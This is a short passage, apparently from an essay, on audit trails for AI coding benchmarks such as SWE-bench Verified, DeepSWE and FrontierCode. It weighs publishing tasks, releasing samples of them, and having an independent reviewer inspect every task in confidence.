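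SWE-bench Verified had part of an audit trail from the start, so it is a useful test of the idea. OpenAI published the annotators' instructions and labels in 2024, and researchers later used them to find faults. But the labels did little to change how companies advertised their scores. A second score would probably have more effect, because it fits in the same table and readers can see at once if the two conflict.

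Private tasks make a benchmark's audit trail harder to verify. Kim could test DeepSWE's reference solutions because Datacurve had published them, but nobody outside Cognition can test FrontierCode's. However, publishing a task also makes it available to every company that trains on public code.

Some benchmark makers publish a sample of their tasks. Pigott released 24 tasks and kept 76 back, and Snorkel AI split its set in half. This works only if the public tasks are typical of the rest. Even if outsiders found no faults in 24 tasks drawn at random from 100, the full set could still contain about ten faulty ones. The makers could instead let an independent reviewer inspect every task in confidence and publish the number and kinds of faults. Readers would have to trust the reviewer, but they would no longer have to rely on the company's word alone.
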